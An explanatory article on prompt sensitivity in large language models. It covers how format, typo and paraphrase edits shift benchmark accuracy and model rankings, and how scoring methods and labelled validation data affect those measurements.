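# Prompt sensitivity in large language models, and why finding the best prompt takes labelled data

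## What a prompt template is and how its accuracy is measured

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a large language model to produce different answers, and to reach a different measured accuracy, when the wording or layout of its input changes but the task does not. A large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, is a program that continues text. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies. A meaning-preserving edit changes a prompt without changing the task or the correct answer, for example by using a different separator, introducing a typo or rewording an instruction. People who build on these models usually encounter prompt sensitivity when they have several prompts that ask for the same thing and want to know which one works best.

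### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model receives text as numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a number. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), describes byte-pair encoding, the common way of building the list of tokens. The algorithm starts with single characters as tokens. It finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a large body of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The finished list holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, and most common English words have their own token, usually with the preceding space included. Capitalising a word can change its tokens, and so the numbers the model receives. GPT-4o's tokenizer treats "anyhow" after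 a space as one token, but splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into "Any" and "how".

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. This loop runs until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

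The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always yield the same text. Most systems instead sample, which means they draw a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. In the toy example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95. Because sampling can produce different answers from the same prompt, anyone studying the effect of an edit has to separate it from this random variation.

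Many tasks that do not look like text continuation can be done this way. To find the sentiment of a sentence, Jurafsky and Martin give the model the text *The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:* and check whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token.

### Templates

Someone who wants a model to do the same job on thousands of inputs writes the surrounding text once and drops each input into it. This reusable text is a prompt template. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting methods, define a template as a function with one or more variables. Filling in the variables yields a prompt, which is one instance of the template. The template takes in all the fixed text around the input: the instruction, the field names, the separators, any worked examples, and whatever the text lays down about the form of the answer.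 (Some authors draw the line more tightly. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, use "instruction template" for a string with placeholders and treat worked examples separately.)

Take a shop that wants to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. One developer might write Template A:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: {review}
Sentiment:
```

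Another might write Template B:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

REVIEW:: {review}
SENTIMENT::
```

The two templates have the same instruction, word for word, but Template B puts the field names in capitals and has two colons where Template A has one. The right answer for the review "The battery died after two days." is "negative" under either template, so swapping one for the other is a meaning-preserving edit. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a pair of multiple-choice templates with a similarly small difference, where "Answer:" in one becomes "ANSWER::" in the other.

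Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define precisely when two prompt formats are equivalent. They build a format out of fields, each with a descriptor ("Review"), a separator (": "), a rule for capital letters, and a slot for the text. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so only the separators, spacing, capitals and numbering style may differ. They excluded synonyms because "Review" and "Comment" might not mean quite the same thing. Templates A and B are equivalent under this definition. The definition doesn't cover reworded instructions, which can also preserve the meaning, but a person has to check that they do.

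A developer's template is often only part of what the model receives. Chat systems generally place a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role and tone, before the user's text. Jurafsky and Martin mention one for Claude Opus 4 that is 1,700 words long.

Templates A and B are zero-shot prompts, meaning that they contain an instruction and no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds some inputs with their correct answers before the input that the model has to deal with. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) writes the general form as a string of joined pieces, which in slightly simplified notation is

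prompt = I + T(x₁, y₁) + … + T(xₖ, yₖ) + Q(x)

Here I is the instruction, each T(xᵢ, yᵢ) is a worked example with its answer, Q(x) is the new input with the answer left blank, and k is the number of examples. With k = 0 the formula reduces to the zero-shot prompt. A two-shot version of Template A would show two reviews, each followed by "Sentiment:" and the right word, and then the new review followed by "Sentiment:" alone. The worked examples follow the same format as the final input, so the choice between ":" and "::" appears in six places instead of the zero-shot prompt's two. Few-shot prompting changes only the prompt, not the model's weights.

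### Scoring an answer

To measure accuracy, evaluators must decide whether the model answered each input correctly. This is hard because a model can express the same answer in many ways. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the "Key Problem" in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, and note that the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. Paying experts to read every reply is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually use one of three automatic methods, each with its own biases.

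With option-probability scoring, the model does not write anything. The evaluator lists the allowed answers, computes how probable each one is as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable as the model's answer. For an answer y made of several tokens, the evaluator adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

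Each extra token lowers this sum or leaves it unchanged, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. As Biderman and colleagues describe, some evaluators therefore divide the sum by the answer's length in tokens or bytes, which can change which option wins. Suppose "positive" has a probability of 0.35, while the two tokens of "somewhat negative" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The longer option has a total probability of 0.30 and loses, but it wins when the log-probabilities are averaged per token.

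The method also requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, scores models with public weights by their option probabilities and closed models by their generated text. A gap between the two groups' results may therefore partly reflect the difference in scoring method.

In exact matching, a program extracts the answer from the model's reply, for instance "positive" from "This phrase is positive", and compares it with the correct one. Some implementations are stricter than others. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes one scorer that accepts the target anywhere in the reply, another that by default looks for it at the end, ignoring capitals and white space, and a third that extracts the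 answer with a search pattern. If the pattern finds nothing, the reply counts as incorrect and stays in the total under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, so a correct answer can be marked wrong because of its wording. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), exact matching is standard for models that have gone through post-training, the stage that teaches them to follow instructions, while option probabilities are more common for models fresh from pretraining.

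The third method uses an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. In Inspect, UK AISI's software, the default judge has to write "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and the software finds the grade with a search pattern. The judge can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words. But it also works from a prompt template, so its verdicts may depend on the wording of the grading instructions.

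The methods can disagree about a single input. Suppose that under Template B, after the review about the battery, the most probable next token is "The" at 0.45, with "negative" at 0.30 and "positive" at 0.12. Option-probability scoring compares only "negative" and "positive", so it records a correct answer. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and might continue "The customer is unhappy with the battery." Exact matching would mark that sentence wrong because it doesn't contain "negative", though an LLM judge would probably accept it. If Template A produces only the word "negative", the two templates will differ on this review under exact matching but not under option-probability scoring.

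### Labels, validation sets and test sets

Measuring a template's accuracy requires knowing the right answers. A label is a trusted correct answer, or a trusted check of correctness, for one input. For each of the shop's reviews, the label would be the word "positive" or "negative" from a person who has read the review. For a programming task, it can be a unit test, a small program that runs the model's code and checks the result. For a mathematics problem, it can be a program that verifies the final answer. The source of the labels must be reliable and must not depend on the prompt being tested. An LLM judge becomes a source of labels only once someone has shown that its judgments can be trusted on the task.

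Developers use labelled examples for several purposes and need a separate set for each. Some examples may go into the few-shot prompt. Others form the validation set (often called the "development set" or "dev set"), which developers use to compare candidate prompts and choose among them. Schulhoff and colleagues describe prompt engineering as a loop of running the template over a dataset, scoring the results and editing the template. Because each edit is based on the scores, the template gradually comes to suit those particular examples. The test set consists of labelled examples that play no part in choosing or improving a prompt. If a developer edits the template after looking at test scores, the test set becomes a validation set.

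Accuracy on either set is the share of inputs that the scoring method marks as correct. If Template A gets 172 of 200 labelled reviews right, its measured accuracy is 86%. The shop already knows the sentiment of those reviews and wants to know how accurate the template will be on future ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. A prompt's true accuracy is the share of correct answers it would get on an unlimited supply of inputs of the same kind. Nobody can observe that number, so the 86% is an estimate from a sample, and another 200 reviews from the same customers might have given 83% or 89%. A small gap between two templates can therefore be due to chance, and the size of gap that chance could plausibly produce depends on the number of labelled examples.

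### Three questions about a changed prompt

Calling a model sensitive to its prompt can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

Individual answers may change even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews are labelled correctly under each of Templates A and B, but 10 of those are correct only under A and another 10 only under B. The shop's monthly accuracy figure would be the same with either template, yet one review in five would be labelled differently. A complaint labelled correctly under one template could be labelled a compliment under the other.

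Average accuracy changes when the gains and losses don't cancel out, for example when model X gets 80 reviews right under template A and 74 under template B. A change in the average requires a change in individual answers, or at least in the verdicts on them, but many answers can change without affecting the average. On a task with more than two options, a model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect any accuracy score.

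The ranking of the models may also change. Suppose a second model, Y, gets 70 reviews right under A and 64 under B. Both models lose six points between A and B, and X is still better. If Y instead gets 77 under A and 78 under B, X leads under A and Y leads under B, so a buyer who tests with only one template picks whichever model does better with that template. The better template also depends on the model, since X does better with A and Y with B. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute performance from relative ranking, and argue that different users need different measures. Someone building a general-purpose model may want steady performance across many phrasings, while someone building one application may only need to know how each model does with its best prompt.

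The questions also differ in whether answering them requires labels. The shop can find out how often the two templates disagree by running both on unlabelled reviews and comparing the outputs. Accuracy and ranking depend on which of the disagreeing answers are right, so somebody has to read the reviews to determine them.

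## How far scores move when only format, spelling or wording changes

Researchers have reported accuracy changes from less than one point to more than 70 when they edit a prompt without changing its meaning. The size of the change depends on what they edited, which models they tested, and whether they report an average or an extreme. Some of the largest changes come from 2023 experiments by Sclar and colleagues, who edited only the formatting.

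### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar and colleagues wrote a program, FormatSpread, that generates equivalent formats from a grammar, meaning a set of rules for building prompts out of parts. The basic part is a field:

field = f(d) + s + {text}

Here d is the descriptor, f sets the capitalization and s is the separator, so this rule produces "Review: {review}" in Template A. Another rule joins several fields with a string such as a line break or " || ", and another builds lists, so multiple-choice options can have labels like "(A)", "A." or "(I)". The permitted separators, spacings and numbering styles are ones people commonly use in prompts.

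A few restrictions keep the resulting formats natural. A separator may not contain a line break unless the string between the fields also contains one. Separators that match in the original format must change together. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the program also changes any mention of them in the instruction.

For a set of equivalent formats p₁, …, pₙ and a labelled dataset D, the spread is the gap between the best and the worst:

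spread = max acc(pᵢ, D) − min acc(pᵢ, D)

If three formats reach 86%, 83% and 79% on the shop's reviews, the spread is 7 points.

Finding the best and worst of 320 formats by testing each one on 2,500 labelled inputs would take 800,000 model calls. FormatSpread avoids most of these calls with Thompson sampling, a method for choosing which slot machines to play when their payouts are unknown and the gambler has a limited number of coins. Here, each format is a machine, and a correct answer is a payout.

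The program stores a Beta distribution for each format. This curve shows how plausible each accuracy between 0 and 1 is. All the curves start centred on the accuracy of the task's original format. If that accuracy is 80%, each format starts with Beta(20, 5), which has a mean of 20/25. In each round, the program draws one random value from every curve, picks the format with the highest draw, and runs it on a small batch of inputs not yet tried with that format. It then adds the number of correct answers to the first parameter and the number of wrong answers to the second. A batch of 20 with 17 correct turns Beta(20, 5) into Beta(37, 8), which is narrower and has a mean of 0.82.

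The program rarely tests a format with poor results, because that format seldom produces the highest draw. It still occasionally tests one with few results, whose curve is wide enough to produce a high draw. After half the calls, the program starts picking the lowest draw in each round to find the worst format, reusing the counts from the first half. In a test with 320 formats and 51,200 calls, this search estimated the spread to within one point of its true value, compared with four points when the calls were divided equally among the formats. The search needs fewer calls but still requires labels, since each update depends on knowing which answers were correct.

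### Formatting effects in models from 2022 and 2023

Sclar and colleagues ran FormatSpread on 53 classification tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice. They fixed the worked examples and their order for each task, so that only the format varied. With only 10 random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The paper's headline figure of 76 points is for LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. The spread remained with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions.

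They then searched 320 formats per task on two models that were more expensive to run. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points, a mean of 11.0 and a maximum of 56.2. LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, because they scored GPT-3.5 on the text it wrote and LLaMA-2-70B on the probabilities it gave the answer options. That difference could affect the spread, since some researchers argue that much prompt sensitivity is an artefact of scoring.

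Very small edits can be enough. On one task, a format with a space after each double colon reached 41.8%:

```
input:: {text}
output:: {text}
```

Without the space, accuracy was 61.6%:

```
input::{text}
output::{text}
```

On another task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. Sclar and colleagues picked these examples because the effect was large. They also tested 30 random single edits on each of the 53 tasks, and 11% of those edits changed accuracy by five points or more under option-probability scoring.

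### Typos, padding and paraphrases

A developer can keep the format constant, but users will still misspell words and phrase things in their own way. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured the effect of such variation on more recent models. They took existing benchmarks and applied 15 kinds of edit, which fall into four groups:

- word-level edits: typos, missing stopwords (small words such as "of" and "the"), spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words and split words
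- padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt
- additions: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrases by GPT-4o: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording

The grouping builds partly on DOVE, a large public dataset of model predictions that Habba and colleagues released in 2025. According to Romanou and colleagues, DOVE varies the instruction and other parts of the prompt but doesn't include word-level edits such as typos.

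An edit counts as meaning-preserving in their study if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. To check this, they took 2,400 questions changed by the four word-level edits most likely to damage a question, and had GPT-5 compare them with the originals. GPT-5 found crucial information missing or altered in five. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time.

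The main experiments used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives average accuracy on the unedited questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, and how many points it changed after three of the edits.

| Model | Unedited accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks at both ends | Paraphrase with new sentence structure |
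|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −16.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | −9.3 | −7.2 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −6.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | −7.1 | −10.5 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | +1.8 |

Typos lowered every model's score by several points. Part of the reason is that the test added so many typos. By default, each word had a 50% chance of receiving typos, and so did each character within an affected word, which is far worse than most people's typing. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for two of the open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell even more, by 6.5 points, when the researchers inserted one to ten spaces after about a tenth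 of the characters.

The effect of padding depends heavily on the model. Quotation marks around the prompt halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly affected GPT-5. Edits can also compound, and some pairs of edits lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on MMLU by as much as 45%.

Paraphrases mostly did little harm to scores. GPT-5 was the exception, with a loss of 5.7 points, but this estimate is very uncertain. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for its largest paraphrase loss ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The harm may have been small partly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that it may turn an awkward question into more standard language that is easier for other models to answer. A person in a hurry might reword the question less helpfully.

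GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so it wrote little or no intermediate working before it answered. With more reasoning it would probably score higher and might lose less to the edits, though the reduction in loss may be small. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's overall accuracy, but its average loss on three word-level edits fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

One of the largest drops in the study was on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where word-level edits cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3 32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the broken spelling into their code, for example writing "numbe r" instead of "number", so the code failed its unit tests. The drop matters to anyone who needs working code, but it doesn't show that the models misunderstood the question, because their logic was often still right.

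### Separating hard questions from prompt effects

A benchmark score mixes questions that a model always gets wrong with questions that it gets wrong only under some prompts. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity from statistics. Let Y be 1 if the model answers an item correctly under a given prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Var(Y) = Var over items (mean of Y over prompts) + Mean over items (variance of Y over prompts)

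The first term is large when some items are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when the same item switches between right and wrong as the prompt changes. Take four items and three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Variance over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
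| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the twelve answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Item difficulty accounts for 0.139 of this, which is the variance of the four item means. The prompt accounts for the other 0.111, which is the average of the last column. The prompt's share is 0.111/0.25, or 44%, which Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score.

In this example, every prompt gets two of the four items right, so the spread is zero. If the model instead got item 3 right only under Prompt 1, the brittleness score would still be 44%, but the three accuracies would be 75%, 50% and 25%. The score therefore measures how often individual items change between right and wrong, not whether average accuracy changes.

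Prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares depend on the edits the researchers chose, and harsher edits would raise them. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so any random variation between runs counts as a prompt effect. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the prompt component as an upper bound.

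*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* contains a real case of gains and losses that cancel out.

Experiments in a 2026 paper added distracting statements to logic problems without changing the correct answers. For GPT-5-mini, 14.8% of answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so average accuracy barely moved even though nearly three in ten answers changed.

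### Which model comes out ahead

An edit that affects models unequally can change their ranking. Sclar and colleagues found that when one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the trailing model had a 14% probability of leading by at least two points under a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 inputs, so sampling error probably doesn't explain most of them. Format rankings also carry over poorly between models. If one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

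Romanou and colleagues ranked their six open models on each benchmark before and after each edit, and found that a single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in order, even a swap between two models that were almost level, so the rank correlations are more informative. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and one swap between neighbours in a list of six gives 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, so the order stayed nearly the same. It was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, which changed the order considerably. Rankings were more stable when prompts included worked examples.

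Averaging over the six benchmarks removes many of these changes. In the table above, typos don't change the order of the six open models. Quotation marks still cause one swap, with Qwen3 8B falling to 62.0%, behind the smaller Qwen3 4B at 68.5%. A buyer choosing between those two models would need to know whether the real prompts use quotation marks in this way.

Wording can also change how models rank on other measures. *MemToC* (2026) tests what models do when a tool's answer conflicts with their answer from memory. Across three wordings of the question, the rate at which a model kept its original answer varied by 7 to 15 points, about as much as it differed between models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest rate under one wording and the lowest under another.

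### Clinical questions

In medicine, a changed answer can matter even if average accuracy is stable. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each question, for example by spelling out abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with lay ones, or changing the framing.

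Much of Alkaeed and colleagues' work went into checking that the versions meant the same as the original. Software that compares sentences by their general content can rate "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as similar, so they used models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept a version only if at least two of three such models found that it and the original implied each other. Two LLM judges and a clinician then reviewed the remaining versions, which left 1,761 of the 2,000.

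On average, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the model's answer, depending on the model and the dataset. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct. This share is higher because each question had about nine rewordings. If 10% of rewordings changed the answer and these changes fell at random, about 61% of questions would have at least one change. The observed share is lower than that partly because the changes cluster in certain questions, and partly because switching from one wrong option to another doesn't affect correctness.

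Reframing the question caused the most changes in answers, while spelling out abbreviations caused few. Medical training did not consistently make models more stable. Some of the instability arose because the researchers compressed the models' weights to 4 bits to save memory. At full precision, 3% of rewordings changed LLaMA 3.1 8B's answers on one dataset, compared with 7% at 4 bits.

Larger models have done better in a similar test. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, using four equivalent prompts in different clinical documentation styles. On a scale where 1 means a model's answers agreed perfectly across the prompts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947. Weaker open models were much less consistent.

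Typos also hurt accuracy more than rewordings did in a system that answers clinicians' questions by searching tables of trial results. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), lower-case text, brand names for drugs and abbreviations for diseases changed exact-match accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, while a typing error in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points.

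### Newer models and fuller prompts

Small changes to a prompt often have little effect on recent models' scores when the prompt explains the task thoroughly. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-nano and two Qwen 3.5 models to classify messages from economics experiments, making about 703,000 calls in total. All four models were released in February or March 2026. As prompts, they used codebooks, the detailed instructions that human annotators had received for the same job.

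Researchers put the same text into five layouts, from headings with bullet points to plain unformatted text, and compared the other four with the standard one. With the full codebook, only 2 of 48 comparisons showed a significant difference. With a one-line description of the categories, 12 of 48 did. Half of those 12 came from Qwen 3.5 9B. The same layout change could help in one case and hurt in another. Paraphrasing zero-shot prompts by translating them into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one point.

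The content of the prompt mattered far more. On one task, replacing the one-line description with the full codebook raised GPT-5.4's score from 47.4% to 81.3%. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that brittleness probably comes from vague prompts or small models. Their evidence supports this, but only for three tasks with unusually precise definitions. Their strict significance threshold (p < 0.001) could also have hidden shifts of a few points.

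A recent model's answers can still change widely with the prompt. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the items in a legal classification task under a standard few-shot prompt, but to only 45.5% under a simpler prompt. The correct answer was "yes" for about half the items. The simpler prompt also dropped the worked examples, so this was a larger change than a meaning-preserving edit, but both prompts were reasonable ways to set the same task.

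Rewording can also make a problem harder without changing its answer. In the logic problems of *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises, so that a statement about what is in front becomes one about what is behind, lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. The rewritten problems may take more steps to solve, so it is debatable whether this drop should be grouped with the effects of formatting changes.

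Models can also be stable on choices that have no correct answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 prompts about which of several concerns to deal with first, and detected no reliable shift in their choices when the prompts were paraphrased. The paper limits this finding to the paraphrases it tested. The results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 likewise apply only to models from early 2026, and later models could be more or less sensitive.

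### Extremes and ordinary use

A search over many tasks and several models found a gap of 76 points between the best and worst formats on an especially sensitive task. The median gap in the same experiments was 7.5 points, and it also compares the best format with the worst. A developer who picks one sensible format is therefore unlikely to score 76 points lower than with another.

The spread also grows with the number of formats. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would raise the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Across 500 formats, they found a median standard deviation in accuracy of about 4 points per task. If the accuracies on a task follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, two formats chosen at random would differ by 4.5 points on average, the best and worst of 10 by about 12, and the best and worst of 320 by about 23. The model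 is equally sensitive to format in all three cases.

The gaps are larger still when the best and worst results are taken separately for each question. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models about 20 rewordings of each problem from three benchmarks. Worst-case accuracy was the share of problems a model solved in every version, including the original, and best-case accuracy was the share it solved in at least one. The average gap between the two was 74.7 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of a set of school mathematics problems, with a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%.

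Phi-4's score of 38.2% combines the least favourable wording of each problem, so no single way of writing the problems produced it. Even a fairly reliable model can score badly on this measure. If it solved each version of a problem with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it would solve all 21 versions of only 34% of the problems. Some rewordings were also substantial, such as recasting a problem for a chef or a detective. Language models checked that the answers stayed the same, but Thakur and colleagues did not measure how far people would agree with those checks.

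The amount of noise in a test also affects the score. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites an estimate that about 14% of health search queries contain typos, whereas the typo test of Romanou and colleagues garbled about half the words in every question. If 14% of a service's questions had typos that bad, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points on those questions, its overall accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points. A poorly chosen template with even a modest effect would lower overall accuracy more, because the template surrounds every input.

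## How much of the movement comes from scoring rules and repeated runs

A drop in accuracy after a prompt edit doesn't always mean the model did worse. The edit may have changed the format of the reply, so that the scoring program missed a correct answer. The score might also have changed if the evaluator had run the old prompt again.

### Correct answers that the scoring program misses

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differ in how they word the instruction, whether they label the options with letters or numbers, and how they ask the model to state its choice. Hua and colleagues scored the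 answers with the usual automatic method where one existed, and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply.

For multiple-choice questions, the usual method was option-probability scoring, which compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the model's reply. One of the templates tells the model to write "I have chosen option" and then its choice. A model that complies starts its reply with "I", so all four letters are very unlikely as the first token, and the most probable of them may not be the option the model would have named a few words later. Text matching can also mark down a correct answer. On questions about stories, a reply of "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

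On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under option-probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the lowest scores were almost certainly scoring failures. For the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. Some of the large format effects that Sclar and colleagues found in LLaMA-2 models may have the same cause, although their prompts included worked examples, which show a model what form the answer should take.

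The judge also made the ranking of models more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the four open models on the multiple-choice benchmarks and for all seven models on MATH. The last column comes from a separate check by human annotators on one model per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
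|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The judge made almost no difference on MATH, a set of competition problems, because MATH's scoring program simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether two are equivalent. Automatic rules can therefore work well if they are written carefully for the task.

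Scoring errors also distort comparisons between models when the prompt stays the same. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer, then compared text-matching scores with correctness labels on 15 tasks. The labels came from a language model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. Text matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score on multiple-choice questions by 23.8 points and moved it down about 18 places in the ranking. Nearly all of that loss arose when the scoring program compared the answer it had found with the correct one. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on open-ended mathematics, mostly because the program couldn't find an answer. The Gemma-3 models lost almost nothing on multiple choice. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), text matching put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, but human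 judgments and an LLM judge both put Qwen ahead.

For some users, a reply in the wrong form is a real failure. If the shop's software looks for the word "negative" and doesn't find it, the complaint gets lost, even if the model classified it correctly. But the remedy is a better parser or a stricter output format, and searching for wording that makes the model classify more accurately would be wasted effort.

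### Steady averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy across templates, but it is weaker for rankings, where the judge raised the correlation on GPQA Diamond only to 0.50. The correlation is 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, but a group that mixes strong and weak models is easier to rank consistently.

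Their human check also shows that individual answers change. Three students judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, the verdict switched between right and wrong at least once for 27% of the questions. For Gemma-2, it switched on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions, even though the model's average accuracy barely varied. These figures count any switch across the 12 templates, so two templates chosen at random would disagree on fewer questions.

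The judge seems reliable in this study. Its verdicts agreed closely with the students' (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same results. Judges do worse when they have no correct answer to compare with. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini chose the same response under two equivalent grading prompts on only 7 of 10 questions, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 8. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but an evaluator should at least keep the grading prompt fixed while comparing templates.

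Hua and colleagues varied only the templates and did not test typos. The 2026 results fit this division fairly well, since rewording mostly had small effects on average scores, while heavy typos lowered every model's score by several points. A typo in a question doesn't change how the model should format its answer, so scoring failures are less likely to explain that drop.

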